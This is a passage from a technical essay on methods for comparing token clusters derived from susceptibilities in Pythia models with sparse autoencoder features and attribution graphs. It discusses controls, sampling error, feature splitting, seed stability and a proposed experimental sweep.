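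Susceptibility clusters could be compared with clusters of raw activations, which have a longer history in language models than SAE features. Gordon and colleagues recount that in 2022 Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and published labels for 183 of them. Activation clusters should match SAE features more often than susceptibility clusters do, because an SAE learns its features from activations. If susceptibility clusters matched equally often, that would be good evidence that susceptibility clustering and SAEs recover similar groups. Clusters of gradients would be another possible comparison.

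**Shuffled membership** tests each cluster separately. For parentheses, it randomly reassigns the cluster labels (C95, C349, C81 and so on) among all the opening parentheses in the sample. Each cluster keeps its size and tokens but loses its particular contexts. If L3-834 fires on 93% of C95 and also on about 93% of the shuffled version, it is a general detector of parentheses. If it fires on only 40% of the shuffled version, it distinguishes the contexts in C95 from others. In clusters with several tokens, such as C143, each digit would be swapped only with other occurrences of the same digit.

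A stricter version would shuffle labels only among tokens that come from the same subset of the Pile and follow the same previous token. This would prevent a feature for mathematical text, or for "p(", from being mistaken for a feature for function names in general. Some clusters would have too few comparable tokens to shuffle, and should count as untested rather than failed.

### Controls for the features

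SAE features need controls too, because an SAE can produce features that look meaningful from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They randomised all the weights in one copy and used the weights from before training in another. In a third, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. For Pythia-70M, the SAEs had 32,768 features per layer, the same number as in Gordon and colleagues' SAEs.

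To score each feature, a language model wrote a description of it from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated it. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained models. The gap between random and trained models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B.

In random models, most of a feature's activation tended to fall on one or a few tokens, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have learned anything from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

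One explanation is that a random layer preserves much of the structure of its input. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz* where most entries of *z* are zero, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few entries of *z* are nonzero. A token that has its own embedding can therefore remain detectable several layers later, even though no layer has learned to detect it.

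An SAE trained on a random Pythia-70M would therefore probably match many single-token clusters. It should match fewer clusters that join different tokens, so it is a useful control for the matches of C143 and C250. The copy with trained embeddings is the stricter control because related words often have similar embeddings, and one feature might cover "smaller", "greater" and "bigger" based on the embeddings alone.

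Later experiments found measures on which trained models do better than random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs from a trained and a random model on several tasks. The trained model's SAEs did much better on most tasks with known answers, including predicting a property of a text from a few features, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. A simple classifier applied directly to the activations was right 94% of the time for the trained model and still 84% for the random model, because much of the information a classifier needs is already in the text.

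The contrast is sharper when the correct answers depend on more than surface patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues with models trained on transcripts of chess games. On a scale from 0 to 1, SAE features from the trained model scored 0.48 for identifying properties of the board, and those from a random model scored 0.11. A high score can still be misleading, because in one control an SAE at an early layer scored 0.52 for reconstructing the position of the pieces, but only 0.01 when the test left out pieces on their starting squares. The equivalent control here would be to leave out clusters that a token or a phrase can predict.

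*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random GPT-2 can also get high scores for their descriptions, but do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. This is hard to reconcile with a simple view of random models as collections of token detectors, since a detector for a common token should reappear. The models and SAEs differ from those of Heap and colleagues, so the two results may not conflict. Either way, a match is more convincing if a retrained SAE contains a similar feature.

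#### Randomising the SAE instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and froze parts of the SAE at random values. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. When they let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points, the SAE scored almost as well as a fully trained one on automated descriptions (0.88 against 0.90).

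The frozen-encoder version is the most relevant to the cluster comparison because a match depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. With a random decoder, the encoder could still learn the firing patterns being matched. With a frozen encoder, each feature fires according to a random combination of the model's activations, and training sets only its threshold and output direction. The best single feature could still classify properties such as sentiment or programming language with 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since some among tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance.

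Some comparisons can still be informative despite these results. Shi and colleagues point out that the frozen SAEs still contain trained parts, and that a test of precise control over a known circuit in GPT-2 Small distinguished frozen decoders from trained ones. Klotz and colleagues found that scores for matching features to human labels of images dropped sharply when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained SAE or random activations. Matching single-token clusters may be a less demanding test than matching image labels, because the token is already part of the model's input, while a label such as the colour of a bird's wing has to be worked out from the pixels.

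### Selection and sampling error

Gordon and colleagues choose a feature and measure its activation frequency on the same contexts, 30 at most. This favours features that happened to do well on that sample. If a feature's true activation frequency over the whole cluster is *f*, the probability that it passes in at least 24 of 30 contexts is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{k=24}^{30} \binom{30}{k} f^k (1-f)^{30-k}.$$

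| True activation frequency | Probability of counting as a match |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 97% |

Searching many features makes it more likely that one below the threshold passes by luck. If a cluster had no feature above 80% but ten at 70%, and those ten passed or failed independently, at least one would pass about 82% of the time. Features that detect the same token tend to pass and fail together, so the true figure would be lower. It also depends on how far down the ranking Gordon and colleagues searched.

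Choosing the feature on one half of the contexts and measuring its frequency on the other half avoids selection bias, because the second half plays no part in the choice. Splitting the existing 30 contexts would leave only 15 for the test, and a feature with a true frequency of 70% would pass about 30% of such tests. The average cluster has 976 tokens, so most clusters can supply far more contexts. With 300 test contexts, the same feature would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The two halves should come from different documents.

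Testing matches on a held-out split removes features that matched by chance, but not token detectors, because a feature for "and" will fire on new occurrences of "and" as reliably as on the old ones. Every comparison group should therefore go through the same split and the same search over three layers.

### Correcting the match rate

With a false-match rate, one can estimate how many clusters have a real counterpart among the features. Let *t* be the true share of such clusters, *s* the sensitivity (the probability that the search finds a match for one of them) and *q* the false-match rate for the rest. The observed match rate *m* combines both kinds:

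$$m = t\,s + (1-t)\,q.$$

Solving for *t* gives

$$t = \frac{m-q}{s-q}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It makes sense only when *m* lies between *q* and *s*. The table applies it to the observed rate of 0.508. The sensitivities and false-match rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

| False-match rate | True share if sensitivity is 0.7 | True share if sensitivity is 0.9 |
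|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2% |

The same 259 matches could thus mean that about two thirds of the clusters have a real counterpart or that almost none do. The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the clusters were independent, the observed rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the correction widens it to 7 points when the false-match rate is 0.1 and to 14 points when it is 0.4. The real margins are wider because several clusters share a feature.

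The meaning of a "real counterpart" depends on the comparison groups. Against random sets of tokens, any common pattern counts, including a shared token, but against groups with shuffled membership, a feature must follow the cluster's contexts as well as its tokens. Even such a match would not prove a shared mechanism, since two separate mechanisms in the model could respond to the same contexts.

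Researchers can use artificial clusters to measure the search's sensitivity, which is how often it finds a counterpart known to exist. They could pick an SAE feature, collect tokens on which it fires strongly, replace a tenth of them with unrelated tokens to imitate an impure cluster, and check whether the search finds a match. They would then repeat this for several hundred features.

The correction should treat single-token and multi-token clusters separately, because both error rates probably differ between them. Token detectors raise the false-match rate for single-token clusters. Sensitivity is probably lower for multi-token clusters, since one feature has to cover most of the tokens. Suppose single-token clusters had a false-match rate of 0.55 and a sensitivity of 0.9, while multi-token clusters had rates of 0.05 and 0.5. The observed match rates of 64% and 20% would then correspond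 to true shares of about 26% and 33%, so multi-token clusters would agree slightly better with the SAE despite matching less often.

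## How do dictionary size and feature splitting change the match?

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with SAEs of only one size, 32,768 features per layer. The match rate could have been different with a smaller or larger dictionary. A larger SAE may replace one feature with several narrower ones, none of which covers 80% of a cluster. It may also have features for rare patterns that the smaller SAE missed.

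### How features split, merge and stop firing

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had a single feature for base64, a code that represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three features in its place: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

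In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing where a more specific one has taken over its role. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from Chanin et al. (2024). If an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", the general feature may not fire on "lion". This happens because SAE training rewards sparsity, and if the direction of the "lion" feature already includes the "starts with L" part, the SAE can rebuild the same activations with one active feature instead of two.

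Absorption could explain why C63 ("will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject) has no match. Suppose the SAE has a general feature for modal verbs, but a separate feature for "will" fires in its place on that word. If a quarter of the cluster's tokens are "will", the general feature fires on at most 75% of the cluster's tokens and fails the 80% rule.

A larger dictionary can also merge features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. This representation is sparser but contains no new information. Merging could improve some matches. For example, a feature for "opening parenthesis in a multiple-choice question" would fit C241 more precisely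 than a general feature for parentheses.

### Is there a correct dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. If SAEs converged on such a list as they grew, researchers could use the largest one they could train and ignore the rest. Leask and colleagues tested this idea on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features.

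One test added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A drop in the smaller SAE's reconstruction error meant that the added feature carried information the SAE had lacked, while a rise meant that the information was already represented and was now counted twice. Features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features were new in this sense. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no similar feature, and its error rose about twice as much as the larger SAE's on text where that feature was active.

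In another test, they trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few other themes. The meta-SAE's features resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so features in large dictionaries are not entirely combinations of simpler ones.

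Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, while large ones contain features that can be divided further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### One cluster and four features

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 tokens. In a small dictionary, one feature fires on all of them and nowhere else. In a larger dictionary, four features replace it, and each fires on a different quarter of the tokens.

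| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Passes the 80% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature in the small dictionary | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Each of the four features | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | No |
| All four together | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The larger SAE represents the cluster just as well, but the cluster no longer has a matching feature. An uneven split can also remove the match, because a feature that covered the whole cluster stops matching once narrower features take over more than 20% of the cluster's tokens.

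A larger dictionary can also raise the match rate. Some of this increase may be luck, because the search has more candidates. The rest comes from rare patterns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as a fixed number of features divided among the patterns in a network's activations. The best division minimises

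$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where *p* is how often pattern *i* occurs, *n* is the number of features assigned to it, and *L* is the loss that remains on that pattern. If one feature is enough for each pattern, an SAE with 1,000 features should represent the 1,000 most common patterns, and doubling its size should add the next 1,000.

Some unmatched clusters might gain a feature this way. Two of them, "these" after "of" (C357) and the last word of "as well as" (C318), involve fixed phrases like "make sure". If the model of Michaud and colleagues is right, clusters should gain matches in order of frequency as the dictionary grows, with the rarest last.

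A larger dictionary can add some matches and remove others, with little net change. If feature splitting removed 60 of the 259 matches and new features matched 70 previously unmatched clusters, the match rate would rise only from 50.8% to 52.7%, although about a quarter of the clusters would have changed status. A comparison of two dictionary sizes should therefore report gains and losses separately.

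### Different seeds give different features

Even two SAEs of the same size can have different features if their weights start from different random values, which a number called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

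SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% of them when trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP block in Pythia-160M. These SAEs differ in both model and dictionary size, but within Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries also overlapped less. Overlap fell when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

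Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for the abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the cosine similarity between that feature and its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. C215, a similar pattern for the "S" after "U." in legal citations, matches L4-6880, but an SAE trained with another seed might have no such feature.

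*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, that differed only in their seed. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's rate partly because a match requires only the decoder directions to agree. The models and dictionary sizes also differ.

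The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to surface forms such as punctuation and word fragments. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features. Many susceptibility clusters concern such patterns, and the average cluster contains about 0.13% of the sampled tokens. Matches for these clusters may therefore be among the least repeatable. But frequency only roughly predicts stability. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were usually unshared, but many unshared features fired more often than the shared ones.

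Together, the directions of the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so these features were not random noise. Each SAE divided that region into different features. A group of features should therefore be easier to reproduce than any one feature in it.

Insufficient training makes the problem worse. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features were closely matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. But the amount of data hardly affected how accurately the best single feature identified a given concept. The overall match rate could likewise stay near 50% when the SAE is retrained, even if many of the matched features change.

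This affects the SAEs that Gordon and colleagues may have used, which Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a retitled version of Lan and colleagues' paper, compares two such SAEs for Pythia-70M with different seeds. Their average similarity at the same layer was 0.376, on a scale where identical SAEs score 1.

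A study with several seeds should report how many clusters have a match in every SAE as well as the average match rate. Suppose five SAEs each match half of the clusters. If they all match the same half, 50% of the clusters have a match in all five. If each SAE matches a random half, about 3% of the clusters have a match in all five and about 97% have a match in at least one.

### Patterns with no natural boundaries

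Some patterns vary continuously, so an SAE has no obvious place to divide them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days, temperatures, ages and colours. The activations for each formed a smooth curve or surface, known as a manifold. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output also changed gradually.

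An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length and whose relative strengths indicate position along it. Or it can tile the manifold, with each feature firing on only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, often with several redundant features for the same stretch. SAEs trained with different seeds can put the boundaries between stretches in different places and reconstruct the activations equally well.

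To see how this affects a match, suppose tokens lie evenly around a circle, a cluster covers a quarter of it, and the features divide the whole circle into equal arcs from a random starting point.

| Features on the circle | Chance that one feature covers at least 80% of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 0% |

With four features, each is exactly as wide as the cluster, but their boundaries usually don't line up with the cluster's. An SAE would match the cluster under some seeds and not others, with no difference in quality. With two features, a match is more likely, but the matching feature's precision is at most 50%.

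Exponents in algebra may be a real example. L3-31787 matches C40 (exponents 3 to 5) and C459 (3 or 4), while L3-3178 matches C143 (4 to 7), C284 (3 to 7) and C492 (3 alone). Both the clusters and the features cover overlapping ranges of numbers. This would fit the two methods dividing a number line into different ranges, although nobody has checked whether Pythia represents exponents on such a line. The cluster for months after a preposition (C294) has no matching feature, which would be expected if the SAE had a separate feature for each month or for a few neighbouring months.

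Manifolds could also stop a larger dictionary from representing more rare patterns. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that extra features kept lowering the loss slightly because each feature could cover a shorter arc. In a simulation with one common manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million different patterns, because most of its features represented parts of the manifold. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it may in real activations, the loss soon stopped falling and the SAEs did not tile the manifold.

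### Clusters that are finer than features

One feature can also cover several clusters. L2-1172 matches the four clusters of "and" (C55, C59, C112 and C367), and L3-23541 matches two clusters of the exponent sign (C2 and C108). If four clusters of equal size share a feature that fires on all their tokens and nowhere else, its precision for each is 25% and its F1 is 0.4. Merging the four clusters raises both scores to 1. The four-way split gives the same numbers, with the roles of cluster and feature reversed.

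In some of these cases, the feature is more abstract than the clusters it matches. L2-30019 matches four clusters of indentation (C17, C106, C216 and C422). C17 contains eight-space indents and C106 contains four-space indents, which are different tokens with the same role. L4-4232 matches four clusters of the word "I" that differ mainly in what comes before it and in the type of text. In the usual examples of abstraction in the susceptibility clusters, one cluster instead joins tokens that may have separate features.

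Clusters can share a feature without belonging together, as L3-1074 and its five unrelated clusters show. A better test is to merge the clusters and measure the feature's precision on the merged cluster. If L2-1172 is a feature for "and", most of its activity should fall inside the merged cluster or on unclustered occurrences of "and". For L3-1074, much of the activity would probably fall on tokens unrelated to any of its five clusters.

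One could also test whether the SAE's other features distinguish the clusters by training a simple classifier on them to separate C55 from C59, using all the tokens on which L2-1172 fires. If the classifier succeeds, the SAE represents the distinction through a combination of features. If it succeeds only with a larger dictionary, the original SAE was too coarse. If it fails at every size, the boundary may come from the clustering procedure, or susceptibilities may respond to something that the SAEs leave out.

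### Matching a cluster with several features

Splitting and absorption are both reasons to compare each cluster with a small set of features. A greedy search starts with the feature that has the highest F1 for the cluster, then repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves the set's F1. The set counts as active on a token if any of its features fires. In the four-way split, F1 rises from 0.40 with one feature to 0.67, 0.86 and 1 as the search adds the other three. For C63, a general modal-verb feature and a feature for "will" might be enough.

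As with single features, the final score should come from documents that the search did not use. The search should also stop at a fixed limit, such as eight features. Otherwise it could cover almost any cluster by adding a detector for every token in it. For example, five letter detectors would cover the variables in C58. Precision would show part of the problem, because those detectors also fire on the same letters elsewhere. Running the same search on comparison groups with the same mix of tokens would show the rest.

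A sparse classifier predicts whether a token belongs to the cluster from a weighted sum of a few feature activations. The weights can be negative, so it can express rules such as "an opening parenthesis, but not in a multiple-choice question", which a greedy search for coverage can't. Researchers already use this method, called *k*-sparse probing, to test whether a few features are enough to recover a known concept. Plotting the score on new documents for one, two, four and eight features would show how widely the SAE spreads each cluster across features.

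A successful set might still consist of unrelated features that happen to cover the cluster. There are two ways to check whether they are parts of one pattern. One is to look for a single feature in a smaller dictionary that takes their place. The other is to check whether their activity is linked, since features that cover different parts of a pattern should rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model to which features are on or off for each input, and use it to find groups of features that are strongly correlated or anti-correlated. They warn that similar decoder directions alone may not reveal these groups.

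#### Nested dictionaries

Another remedy is to change how the SAE is trained. A nested or "Matryoshka" SAE, named after Russian dolls, learns several dictionary sizes at once. Its training loss includes a reconstruction error for each size:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert^2,$$

where *â*ₘ is the activation vector rebuilt from only the first *m* features. If the sizes are 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, the first 2,048 features have to work without help from the others. A modal-verb feature among them can't leave "will" to a later feature without raising the error of the smallest dictionary. General features should therefore survive alongside specific ones.

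Nesting the dictionaries would make it easier to compare sizes, because the smaller dictionaries are parts of the larger one. A cluster might match one of the first 2,048 features, while a finer version of the cluster matches a later feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites earlier work that found features ordered this way were more consistent between training runs. But the researcher chooses the sizes, so the language model does not necessarily use the same levels.

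### Optimal transport between dictionaries

Optimal transport compares two whole dictionaries without requiring each feature to have exactly one partner. It gives each feature a weight, then finds the way to move the weight from one dictionary's features to the other's with the smallest total penalty. In the method that Suvorikova and colleagues published in November 2026, a feature's weight is its energy (its average squared activation) as a share of the dictionary's total. The penalty for moving weight between two features is 2(1 − ρ) per unit of weight, where ρ is their co-activation, which is 1 when the two activations are always proportional.

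The resulting table gives how much of each feature's energy goes to each feature in the other dictionary. Row *j* must add up to *a*ⱼ, the energy share of feature *j* in the first dictionary, and column *k* must add up to *b*ₖ, the energy share of feature *k* in the second. The method adds a small penalty, with strength ε, that spreads the energy out and makes the table easier to compute.

For a feature that splits cleanly, the co-activation has a simple form. Suppose feature *j* has energy *E*, and feature *k* has the same activation as *j* on some inputs and is zero on the others. If *k* keeps a share *s* of the energy, the average product of their activations is *sE*, so

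$$\rho = \frac{sE}{\sqrt{E \cdot sE}} = \sqrt{s}.$$

A part with a quarter of a feature's energy therefore has a co-activation of 0.5 with the whole feature, and a part with half has about 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.7, any part with less than 49% of the original energy would fail to match. The transport table still accounts for all four quarters, assigning 25% of the original feature's energy to each.

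Absorption produces a different pattern in the match. Suppose a modal-verb feature loses 25% of its energy to a feature for "will". In a simplified case with only these two features in each dictionary, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the optimal plan sends 75% of the general feature's energy to its reduced counterpart and 25% to the absorbing feature. All of the original "will" feature's energy also goes to the absorbing feature. In a full dictionary, thousands of features share the same energy, so the percentages may be less clean.

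The table can also reveal one-sided matches. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds for a small model trained on children's stories. Two features both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second feature's energy. The first feature thus resembles part of the second, and a single similarity score would not show which was broader.

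Applying the method directly to susceptibility clusters would be awkward. A cluster could count as a feature with an activation of 1 on its own tokens and 0 elsewhere, but the method must assign all of the SAE's energy. It would therefore assign the energy of features for patterns with no cluster to unrelated clusters, unless the researcher added a "no cluster" category. The choice of weights also matters. When Suvorikova and colleagues weighted features equally instead of by energy, clear evidence that the SAEs differed more on one topic than another largely disappeared.

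Optimal transport seems more useful as an intermediate step. For instance, it could identify which features in a large dictionary correspond to L3-834 in a smaller one, and the usual F1 calculation could then compare that whole group with C95. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method only on SAEs of equal size, so it would first need to be tested on dictionaries of different sizes.

### A sweep over size, sparsity, seed and resolution

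To separate these effects, a researcher would have to vary four things. The following settings would suit Pythia-14M, the model that produced the 510 clusters:

| Variable | Settings | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 2,048, 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 features | Features may split, merge or become available for rare patterns |
| Sparsity | 16, 32 and 64 active features per token | It changes how broadly each feature fires |
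| Seed | Five for each combination | Some matches depend on the random start |
| Cluster resolution | Coarser, original and finer clusters | The clusters may be finer or broader than the features |

This requires 60 SAEs for each layer. They should all be trained on the same text in the same order, with enough text to train the largest dictionary. With 32 active features per token, the average feature fires on 1.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and 0.02% in the largest, so features in the largest dictionary have far fewer training examples. If the results for the largest SAEs still change with further training, they are weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size.

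The coarser clusters should come from merging the clusters with the strongest links in the susceptibility graph, and the finer ones from repeating the search inside each cluster. Merging clusters because they share an SAE feature would make the clusters and features agree by construction.

At each setting, the researcher would compute the best F1 for a single feature and for a set of up to eight, and run the same searches on comparison groups. The two curves could take several shapes as the dictionary grows:

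| Best single feature | Best set of features | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays level | Features are splitting, but the SAE still represents the clusters |
| Rises | Rises | The SAE is adding features for rarer clusters, if the comparison groups improve less |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then levels off | Features are about as broad as the clusters at the peak and split after it |
| Falls | Falls | The larger SAEs need more training, or represent the clusters less well |
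| Stays level | Stays level | Agreement doesn't depend on size, or gains and losses cancel out |

If the match peaks at some dictionary size, a rough calculation suggests where. With 32 active features per token, the average feature is as common as the average cluster when the dictionary has about 26,000 features, close to the size that Gordon and colleagues used. With 64 active features, the figure is about 51,000. Features and clusters both vary widely in frequency, so the real peak could be elsewhere, but it should move towards larger dictionaries as the clusters get finer. If it does, the two methods are probably dividing the same patterns at different levels of detail. If the peak stays in the same place at every cluster resolution, it more likely reflects the quality of the SAEs.

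Researchers who can't train 60 SAEs should start with five seeds at 32,768 features. If changing the seed alone moved the match rate by ten percentage points, they couldn't tell whether a five-point difference between two SAEs of different sizes came from the size or the seed.

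## How can a group of tokens be compared with attribution graphs?

Gordon and colleagues cluster the opening parentheses of function calls separately from those of multiple-choice options, and they suggest that the two uses involve different mechanisms. Attribution graphs are better suited than SAE features to testing this suggestion, because each graph traces how features lead to a particular predicted token. A matching SAE feature can't test it, because it describes the model's state at only one place. If the suggestion is right, the graphs for two function-call parentheses should resemble each other more than either resembles the graph for a multiple-choice parenthesis.

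No published study appears to have compared susceptibility clusters with attribution graphs. The closest recent work, by Ji and colleagues, compares parts of a model instead of groups of tokens. They used interventions to trace how Pythia-1B matches nested brackets, and identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit. They ranked the 144 components twice, once by the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain a component's weights, and once by the effect of removing the component. The rankings correlated at 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Agreement on an artificial task may therefore not carry over to natural text.

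### Gradient clusters and their circuits

Two older studies come closer in design, because one grouped tokens by how a model predicts them and the other looked for the circuit behind each group. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) grouped tokens by their loss gradients. A token's gradient lists how much its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If a model uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's weights should be similar.

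They used 10,000 tokens from the Pile and a Pythia model with 19 million non-embedding parameters, a count that matches Pythia-70M. Every token had a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave it a probability of at least 90%. They left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, partly because their method had trouble grouping these. For each pair of tokens, they computed the cosine similarity *c* of the gradients and converted it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π. They then divided the tokens into 400 groups with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm.

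Most of the clusters contained a single predicted token, as most susceptibility clusters do, though usually for a coherent reason. One exception grouped different numbers that continued a sequence. To validate the method, Michaud and colleagues also ran it on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes didn't match the known subtask frequencies. The gradients evidently carried information about the mechanism, but the cluster boundaries were less reliable.

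Gordon and colleagues note that gradient clusters and susceptibility clusters would be formally related if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, meaning that every change to the weights affected the loss. In trained networks, many weight changes barely affect the loss, so results for one kind of cluster may not hold for the other.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the next step and computed a circuit for each cluster. They used Pythia-70M, with SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Their clusters came from gradients, activations or estimated effects, for up to 100,000 tokens. The importance of a feature with activation *a* is its indirect effect, the change in the token's loss when the feature is set to zero:

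$$\mathrm{IE} = \ell_{xy}\big(\text{with } a = 0\big) - \ell_{xy}.$$

Measuring this separately for every feature would be slow, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. They then added up each feature's effects over all positions in the text, averaged the totals over the cluster's tokens, and kept the features with the largest averages.

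This produced thousands of circuits, and some showed that a cluster was a mixture. One cluster contained the word "to" before a verb. Its circuit had one set of features for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and another for phrases with an object in between, as in "asked us to". The circuit for a cluster of number sequences combined features for counting upwards in general with features for particular patterns, such as a "3" that appeared earlier after the same word.

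Marks and colleagues judged these cluster circuits only by inspection and called evaluating them an open problem. Their quantitative tests concern a grammar task in which the model must choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They kept a circuit's nodes, replaced every other node with its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shared over 85% of its features with the circuit for "The athlete that the managers like". These two constructions would be a useful test for any measure of graph similarity, since their circuits should score as similar.

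Neither study measured whether tokens in one cluster have more similar circuits than tokens in different clusters. Averaging the circuits in a cluster also makes this hard to determine later. If half the tokens use one set of features and half use another, the average circuit contains both sets, just as it would if every token used all of them. A comparison therefore needs a separate graph for each token.

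### Choosing a model

Both methods should run on the same model. The published susceptibility clusters are for Pythia models, but recent work on attribution graphs mostly uses other models. For instance, *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses a public cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. It is unclear whether any Pythia model has public transcoders for every layer.

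Pythia-14M is the natural choice for this comparison because the 510 clusters were found in it. It also has only six MLP blocks, so training a set of transcoders for it would not take much work. EleutherAI's software trains transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

Another option is to build graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, without a transcoder, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *ADAG*. They cite their earlier work, in which a better attribution method made neuron circuits about as sparse as SAE circuits, so these circuits may not be as unmanageably large as the grammar results above suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are nearly the same as single neurons, and that the features that change between training seeds are mostly those without such a match. Running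 the comparison on both kinds of graph would show whether a result depends on one particular transcoder.

### From tokens to feature vectors

The comparison then has four steps.

1. Choose a token that occurs in several clusters. The opening parenthesis is a good start, with three clusters for function calls (C81, C95 and C349) and two for multiple-choice options (C241 and C316). Draw 30 occurrences from each, all from different documents, which gives 150 graphs and 11,175 pairs.
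2. Build one graph for each occurrence, starting from the logit of the parenthesis at the prediction position. Use the full context from the susceptibility calculation, not a short window.
3. Add up the influence of each feature over all positions in the text. The graph becomes a list of numbers, one for each feature.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, and compare the average within clusters with the average between clusters.

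The full context matters because features often depend on distant text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain why a neuron fired in the first three layers, but not in later layers.

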